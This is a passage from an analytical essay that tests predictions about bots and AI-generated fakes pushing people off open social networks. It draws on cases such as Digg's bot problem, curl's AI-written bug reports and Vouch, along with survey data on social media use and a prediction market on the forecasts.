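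These spammers wanted to raise the Google ranking of other websites, so they could profit even if no person on Digg answered them. Fake votes also changed what everybody saw, so they did damage even if nobody chose to deal with a fake. For both reasons, the bots were harder to get rid of than Doucet's lemons, which depend on somebody answering.

Mezzell also blamed network effects, which he called "a wall" because people who move to a new platform have to bring their friends, and admitted that Digg had not been different enough from its rivals. A company whose product did not catch on has some reason to prefer bots as the explanation. Mezzell gave no figures for how many real users Digg had or how many left because of fakes, so the case is better evidence that bots can overwhelm a new site's defenses than that people log off in response. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts, fewer than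 Reddit removes on an average day, but a new site has far fewer real users, so the same number of bots makes up a larger share of its accounts, and it has less money to fight them.

### Open-source projects and outsiders

Open-source software projects publish their code and have traditionally let anyone propose changes or report flaws. Recently they have had trouble with real people submitting machine-written work. This is related to Doucet's problem but different from it, and it shows what happens when approaching a stranger takes almost no effort.

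Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations. The project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws, but during 2025 it filled up with AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. According to an account of his talk on LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg first added a form that required reporters to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. He ended the bounty at the start of February 2026, which removed the financial reward for bad reports but did not make them harder to send.

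Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk reports were gone by April. Reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, people had used AI for almost all of them, and 15% to 16% described a real vulnerability, about the same share as before AI. Ending the bounty was probably only part of the reason. AI tools were improving during the same months, and developers on many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

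The reports got better, but for a time in October curl was getting about ten a day, and Stenberg wrote that key maintainers felt overloaded. The project decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public, where more people can help (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). It also limited each contributor to two open pull requests, or proposed code changes, at a time (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). The project now asks people in its disclosure policy to explain themselves in their "own human voice".

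Proof of personhood would have helped little here, because the reporters were already people. The maintainers also couldn't simply stop answering, as Doucet's telephone owner does. Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports because some of them describe real flaws in software that runs almost everywhere. Even when five out of six reports reveal no vulnerability, the project still has to read them all, much as people in the earlier table put up with 82% fakes when a real contact was valuable enough.

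Other projects restricted contributions from strangers. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, which stops people from contributing to a project until someone trusted there has vouched for them. Members can also block bad contributors by "denouncing" them. Willison (2026) described Vouch as a response to a flood of worthless AI-generated pull requests. According to its documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, the effort of submitting a change no longer shows that a contributor can be trusted. Galdin and Silbert found the same loss of signal in job proposals.

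Vouching requires an existing member to take responsibility for a newcomer, as with an invitation to a private group. This is easy for a person with friends inside. An operator with a thousand fake accounts has to persuade a member to admit each one, or find one careless member who will admit them all. Groups can limit that damage by recording who admitted whom and removing members who vouch for fakes, along with the accounts they admitted. The Vouch system lets each project decide whether to impose such penalties.

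Honest newcomers lose out, as did the boat owners whom Akerlof's Hong Kong shopkeeper had never met. A talented programmer who knows nobody may have no way to earn the first vouch. In *Show HN*, a post on a forum for programmers, the developer rosslazer described an index that collects projects' public Vouch lists and gives each person a score, with more weight for popular projects. He planned to let other projects use it to approve contributors automatically. People would then not have to earn trust from scratch at every project, but one bad vouch could get someone approved by many projects, and those projects would not know the person who gave it.

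### Scott Alexander's case for the open internet

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, without mentioning Doucet, argued on Astral Codex Ten that defenses of this kind would keep open sites usable. He was answering another blogger, Philosophy Bear, who feared armies of propaganda bots and advised people to log off and organize in person.

Alexander began with social filters. Because he is a well-known writer, many strangers already feign friendship to win his support, and he ignores nearly all of them. He answers people he knows, people with some standing in a community, and people who have said something original. Less famous users have a similar filter in small online communities with private jargon and high standards. If social filters failed, sites could ask for proof of humanity, perhaps by having Google or Facebook confirm that an account had years of normal activity. They could also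 charge for accounts. He thought a bot operator could afford one account but not a separate one for each of thousands of targets, and moderators would notice a single account that wrote to thousands of people.

His broadest argument was that by the time logging off looks sensible, social media companies will badly want to stop the bots, and users will accept annoying measures that they would refuse today. Since such measures seemed possible, he expected companies to adopt them. He also thought that fear of a backlash would restrain companies from advertising through bots, because he would never buy another Pepsi if a friend he had known for a year turned out to be a Pepsi bot.

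Saying something original is a poor test of being human now that AI comments on r/changemyview have changed members' minds more often than human ones did. Charging for accounts also deters a small operation less than the mass campaign Alexander had in mind. At $8 per account per month, the Zurich team's 34 accounts would have cost $1,360 over five months, or about 90 cents a comment. Alexander expected most of the bots to promote crypto scams, and scammers have no brand to protect from a backlash.

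The incentive argument has a mixed record. Reddit earned $895 million in its latest quarter, $847 million of it from advertising, according to Novaknown, using checks that most users never see. That supports Alexander's view that a large open site can carry on, although advertising revenue does not measure how many of the conversations are real. Digg also had a strong incentive to stop the bots but could not. Alexander could fairly reply that Digg never tried his harsher remedies, since Mezzell mentions neither payment nor proof of personhood. But a new site that demanded a fee or an iris scan would find it even harder to attract people from Reddit.

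Alexander and Doucet reach different conclusions but agree on several points. Alexander was less worried that every defense against bots would fail than that companies and governments would use bots as an excuse to take away people's privacy. He also expected fewer chance friendships as chatbots improved. A woman he did not know once messaged him on Facebook, and he was about to block her as spam when she added that she had read his blog. They had a good conversation. He expected to block more such people in the future, much as people in Doucet's example leave the telephone unanswered, though he thought this would matter only in marginal cases.

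On the evidence so far, Alexander is closer to the truth about big established sites, which can keep working despite many fakes, and Doucet is closer about new or thinly staffed sites that depend on strangers. Alexander's forecasts will not settle the matter, because they concern only those his readers have already befriended or chosen to follow. He gave a 95% chance that in 2030 fewer than 10% of his readers would report having had a good friend for over a month who was, or probably was, secretly a chatbot. He also gave an 85% chance that the median reader would estimate that bots made up 5% or less of the Twitter accounts they follow. Both forecasts could come true even if real strangers found it much harder to get an answer.

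## The seven predictions and what has happened since

Doucet's essay expects fake people to affect much more than the sites where they appear. In condensed form, its seven predictions are:

1. The big open networks decline, and fragmented silos increasingly replace them.
2. People put a premium on accounts verified as human, and platforms increase surveillance.
3. Private socializing becomes more prized.
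4. Explicitly offline culture makes a comeback and even becomes a fetish.
5. Some people get drawn deeper into the online world.
6. Civilization adapts, and cultures that favor family and face-to-face life do better than others.
7. Real estate prices continue to rise.

The second prediction has begun to come true, as Reddit's checks on suspicious accounts show. Doucet wrote that many of these trends were already under way and would accelerate, so a trend that merely continued after 2022 is weak evidence for him. To support his argument, the trend must have sped up because of fake people.

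### Big social networks

People in rich countries do seem to be spending less time on social media. The Irish Times' *Has social media finally peaked* (2025), reprinted from the Financial Times, reports data from the research company GWI on 250,000 adults. Adults in the developed world averaged 2 hours and 20 minutes a day at the end of 2024, almost 10% less than in 2022. Teenagers and people in their twenties cut back most. Use was still rising in North America, however.

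The timing fits poorly with Doucet's explanation, because use peaked in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. GWI (2023) was already reporting a worldwide fall by June 2023, too early for chatbots to have filled the networks with fakes. Use had also shrunk or leveled off in about half of the countries surveyed by early 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *These are the countries that spend the most and least time* (2020), and the pandemic then pushed it up again in many places. According to the Financial Times article, the recent fall is more than lockdown habits wearing off, since use rose and fell along a smooth curve over more than a decade. Such a curve doesn't look like a reaction to chatbots either.

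S&P Global (2025) found that US adults' daily use fell from 2.7 hours in early 2023 to 2.4 hours in the third quarter of 2025, while Gen Z adults' use rose from 4.5 to 5.1 hours. GWI found nearly the reverse, with North Americans the exception to the decline and young people cutting back fastest.

Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used two large election surveys instead. The average American adult used 2.69 platforms in 2020 and 2.61 in 2024, a drop that sampling error could explain. The share using none of the listed platforms changed more, rising by about 12 percentage points among people 65 and over and about 7 points among those under 30. About half of that period was before ChatGPT's release.

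Pew Research Center asks Americans which platforms they ever use, and most of the big ones have held steady or grown.

| US adults who ever use | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 81% | 84% |
| Facebook | 69% | 70% |
| Instagram | 40% | 51% |
| TikTok | 21% | 37% |
| WhatsApp | 23% | 33% |
| Reddit | 18% | 25% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 23% | 18% |

The table is hard to reconcile with a general move away from open networks. Reddit, where people talk mostly to strangers, gained users. However, Pew changed how it collects answers during those years, and someone who opens Facebook twice a year still counts as a user.

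X is the only platform that has clearly declined, and Doucet had wondered whether Elon Musk's management would make it fail. Politics explains its decline better than fakes do. Törnberg found that Democratic voters' share of posts on Twitter was about 45 percentage points larger than Republican voters' in 2020, but that Republicans had a modest lead by 2024. Many Democrats still visited but posted much less. Doucet expected silos to replace the big networks, but Törnberg found that platforms outside the main seven had not gained users overall, despite the launch of Threads and Bluesky.

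AI has even sent people to an open network, Reddit. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, can cite most Reddit communities but not those with adult content. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) compared the two groups and found that the summaries raised daily comments by 12% in the communities that could be cited. Google's later AI Mode, which lets people ask the AI follow-up questions, largely erased the gain for content based on personal experience.

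Kemp (2026) counts 5.79 billion social media "user identities" worldwide, up 5.4% in a year, and says that claims of social media's death are misinformation. But an influx of fake accounts would also raise that count. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, part of the same series of reports, notes that the platforms' adult audience exceeds the adult population in several countries, though this is partly because children lie about their age. Surveys are a better guide, and in GWI's survey 93.8% of online adults said they had visited a social network in the past month.

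### Why people post less

People can also stay on a network and say less, as real senders do in the lemons model when they stop getting replies. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reports in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) that 49% of adult social media users in Britain actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Ofcom changed its survey method in between, so the true drop may be smaller or larger. In Incogni's *The great digital fatigue*, a June 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 55% said they posted less than they had five years earlier.

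The reasons people gave Incogni have little to do with fakes. When it asked what could make them delete their accounts, the most common answer was a threat to privacy or security, followed by harassment, bullying or hate speech. Incogni sells privacy services, so it benefits from the first answer. Political content made 44% want to withdraw. Fake accounts may be behind some of the harassment and political quarrels without the victims knowing, but these people mostly worry about what others will do to them, whereas Doucet's telephone owner worries that the caller isn't genuine.

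People tend to complain more about the AI content they see online than about whom they meet there. Briefly's *Gen Z pulling back from social media, except TikTok, survey finds* summarizes what appears to be a Harris Poll survey, in which 39% of Gen Z said they were seeing more low-quality AI content, which made social media feel "less human". *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people talk about AI "slop", found that users were angry at the platforms for recommending it and that some also suspected bots of inflating its audience.

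The closest evidence for Doucet's mechanism comes from two studies cited in *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated writing for Wikipedia. One found that even simple bots on Reddit weakened people's attachment to individual communities and reduced direct contact between users. In the other, Wei and Tyson found that fewer people signed up for Pixiv, an art site, after AI-generated pictures arrived there. Neither study shows people avoiding bots that pass as human, but both found that automation made a community less attractive to humans, which the usage figures can't show.

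### Private groups and the dark forest

Doucet's third prediction is that people will increasingly value invitation-only groups. As a game developer, he also expected a surge in multiplayer games for small groups of friends, though he noted that Minecraft and Among Us were already doing well on that model.

Messaging apps are popular, though not all of them are growing. WhatsApp is the platform that social media users most often name as their favorite, and its typical Android user opens it more than 20 times a day, according to DataReportal. But Kemp reports that the share of online adults using Facebook's Messenger fell from 41.0% at the end of 2023 to 36.9% two years later. None of these figures separates group chats among friends from chats with family or messages from shops. Incogni's finding that 53% of people have become stricter about who can see their posts is closer to what Doucet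 meant.

But this retreat began before chatbots. According to the GWI data in The Irish Times, the shares of people who say they use social platforms to meet new people, express themselves or keep up with friends have each dropped by over 25% since 2014.

The writer Yancey Strickler gave an explanation that fits those dates better in a 2019 essay, before ChatGPT existed. He argued that advertising, tracking and trolling were driving people out of public view and into newsletters, podcasts and private chats. He compared the web to the dark forest in Liu Cixin's science fiction, where civilizations stay silent because anyone who reveals their position may be attacked.

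Doucet and Strickler predict much the same retreat for different reasons. Doucet expects people to stop answering because the speaker may be fake, while Strickler expects them to stop speaking because the audience may be hostile. A perfect test of whether someone is human would solve only the first problem, since verified humans can still be hostile. The answers to Incogni's survey seem closer to Strickler's explanation, as does Ofcom's finding that 49% of British adults worry about their posts causing them problems later, up from 43% a year earlier.

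The two accounts can also be combined. Maggie Appleton, a designer and writer, extended the dark forest idea to generative AI in January 2023. She expected machine-made content to push more people into private spaces and force those who stayed in public to prove they were human.

Erin Kissane's essay *Against the Dark Forest* objects that the "dark forest" metaphor makes a hostile internet look natural, when it results from how companies chose to build and run public networks. The objection also applies to Doucet. He treats fakes as something that simply turns up, like lemons on a used-car lot, but the company running a social network decides whose messages reach strangers and which posts to recommend. If it stopped recommending new accounts to people who hadn't asked for them, the same number of fakes would do less harm.

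### Offline life

Prediction four is about what people admire as well as what they do, so polls about intentions are of some use here. About half of Americans cut back on social media in 2025, according to an American Psychiatric Association poll cited in SAN's *In 2025, Americans ‘detoxed’ from social media. In 2026, they’re quitting altogether* (2026). A Deloitte survey of more than 4,000 British consumers, quoted by Human Progress, found that nearly a quarter of them, and nearly a third of Gen Z, had deleted a social media app in the previous year, though people can delete and reinstall an app in seconds.

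Buying a simpler phone is a firmer commitment. Axios' *Gen Z leads drive away from social media* (2026) describes Dumb.co, which grew out of a challenge to spend a month offline and sells flip phones that replace smartphones. The company had sold "hundreds" of its latest model, a small number for a firm at the center of a trend story, though other companies sell such phones too.

If people are logging off to be with others, time-use surveys should show more socializing. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), Americans spent 35 minutes a day socializing in 2025, down from 41 minutes in 2015. On an average day, 30% socialized as a main activity, down from 38%. Time spent on games and leisure computer use, which includes social media, rose from 25 to 37 minutes. The survey is missing six weeks of data from late 2025 because of a government shutdown, but the decline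 began much earlier. Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, reports that socializing among people aged 15 to 24 fell from an hour a day to 35 minutes over 20 years. Her explanations include smartphones, remote work and the closure of places to meet.

Offline company could become more valued because it is getting scarcer. Prediction four may then come true only as a fashion, while people keep seeing less of each other.

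### AI companions

Doucet expected some people to become more absorbed in online life because AI would create new kinds of addiction, which he compared to refined sugar. S&P Global's figures for Gen Z fit this prediction, as does one finding in Törnberg's data. Between 2020 and 2024, the shares of Americans who used many platforms and who used none both grew slightly, while the share in between shrank. Neither finding shows that AI was the attraction.

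AI companions are a more direct test. Ofcom found that 54% of British adults use AI, and that 12% of those users, or about 6% of all adults, use it for conversation. Among users aged 25 to 34, the share is 19%. Some of them want advice about a breakup or company while working from home, which is very different from addiction. Romance seems rarer. Kemp describes a survey in which Anthropic asked 80,508 people what they wanted from AI, and estimates that about 550 of them, or 0.7%, wanted a romantic connection above all.

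*When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) describes products that go beyond a single AI companion. On Social.AI, one person posts to an audience of only AI agents, and on Chirper the agents talk to each other while people can only watch. Users of these services knowingly choose the social network full of fake people that Doucet described. For now, AI takes up little time compared with older entertainment. The typical Chinese internet user spends about three hours a month on generative AI and almost 23 hours on long videos, according to Chinese government figures that Kemp cites.

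AI companions raise doubts about two of Doucet's assumptions, that people need human contact and that AI will not be a perfect substitute for it. If a chatbot satisfies someone, a fake contact is no longer a lemon to that person, who has no reason to log off. Both assumptions could still be true, however, because people may choose an imperfect substitute if it takes less effort. Suppose an evening with a friend is worth 10 points but takes 7 points of effort to arrange, while an evening with a chatbot is worth 4 and takes half a point. The friend is better company, but after subtracting the effort, the evening with the chatbot is worth 3.5 points and the evening with the friend is worth 3. Someone who reasons this way every evening may end up lonely, as Doucet's comparison with sugar suggests.

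This gives people who are tired of open networks a second way out. Doucet expects them to look for humans they can trust, but some may prefer a machine that doesn't pretend to be anything else. They would face no information asymmetry, so verification would not bring them back. In *Logging off from AI?*, a short response to the essay, Belshaw sees nothing particularly wrong with emotional exchanges with AI. He objects to living that way, which he calls "a solipsistic existence" that may not help people flourish.

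### Offline cultures and natural selection

Doucet's sixth and most sweeping prediction is that addictions will keep many people in coming generations from having children, and that cultures with strong families, regular face-to-face contact and help in finding a spouse will do better. He expects Mormons to be very successful in the coming century and adds that "the future is African".

In the comments on Doucet's *How many of my predictions*, the main Manifold market, a trader named Vincent Bernardi offered to bet that none of the essay's claims that depended on natural selection would come true, because everything else in human history moves faster. Doucet replied that he had left those claims out of the market for that reason. He thought even one generation might be enough for some biological changes, but agreed that cultural change would probably outweigh them in humans.

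The list still includes the cultural half of the prediction. A child born when the essay appeared will be five at the end of 2027, so differences in family size will hardly have begun to matter. The prediction also includes no measure of success and no definition of an offline culture. According to the World Economic Forum's *Which countries spend the most time on social media?* (2022), Nigerian internet users spent the most time on social media of any country surveyed, at more than four hours a day, and Japanese users spent the least, at 51 minutes. Kenya had the highest rate of AI use among the 54 countries in Kemp's report. If African cultures are the ones that succeed, they may also be very online. But national averages are a poor guide to culture, because young populations use social media more and the averages reflect age as much as culture.

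### Real estate and Ricardo's law of rent

Doucet gives two reasons to expect real estate prices to rise. People who log off will pay more to live near others in dense places with good amenities, and higher productivity will raise the price of land. The second reason comes from the economist David Ricardo, who argued in the early 19th century that the rent of a piece of land equals its advantage over the best land anyone can use for free.

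Suppose the same work produces 100 bushels of grain on the best farm, 80 on a middling one and 60 on poor land that is free to use. A tenant will pay up to 40 bushels for the best farm and 20 for the middling one, because that leaves 60, the same as on the free land. If a new plow raises every yield by half, to 150, 120 and 90, the rents become 60 and 30. Landowners collect 30 of the 120 extra bushels, and the farmers keep the rest. But if the plow raises yields only on the best farm, its rent rises from 40 to 90 and the owner gets all of the gain.

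Doucet's claim that real estate tends to absorb productivity gains depends on where the gains occur. If AI made people in a few cities much more productive, it would mostly enrich the landowners there. AI that worked equally well in a remote village would raise rents less, and might lower city rents if people no longer had to live near their jobs.

Doucet also doesn't say whether to adjust for inflation. If a $400,000 house sells for $440,000 five years later, while other prices rise by 12%, its nominal price has risen by 10% but its real price has fallen by about 2%. Over five years, ordinary inflation can make the nominal version of the prediction come true even if AI has no effect. Even a real increase would not show that people were seeking company, because people who stay in also want bigger and more comfortable homes, and Pandey lists such homes among the reasons people socialize less.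 A better test would be whether prices rise faster in dense, sociable neighborhoods than elsewhere.

### What the betting is worth

The Manifold market will close at the end of 2027, and Doucet will then decide how many of the seven predictions are holding up "in my sole opinion". In June 2025, 22 traders expected 4.5 of them to hold up.

That number is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. An expected total is the sum of the separate probabilities, so 4.5 could mean that traders gave four easy predictions a 90% chance each and the other three only 30% each. Rising house prices would also count as much as the decline of open networks. The market's short descriptions mostly leave out the cause, so Doucet could fairly count a prediction as correct even if fake people did not contribute to the outcome.

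Phrases such as "increased premium" and "resurgence" have no threshold, so traders are partly guessing how generously Doucet will interpret them. He knows what he meant by them and has been open about his doubts, but his question about sock-puppet swarms was still unresolved months after betting ended. Prices on Manifold can also become outdated because, as a commenter on *How I learned to stop trusting prediction markets* suggests, people may forget bets that involve no real money. With only 22 traders, a few forgotten bets could account for much of the 4.5.
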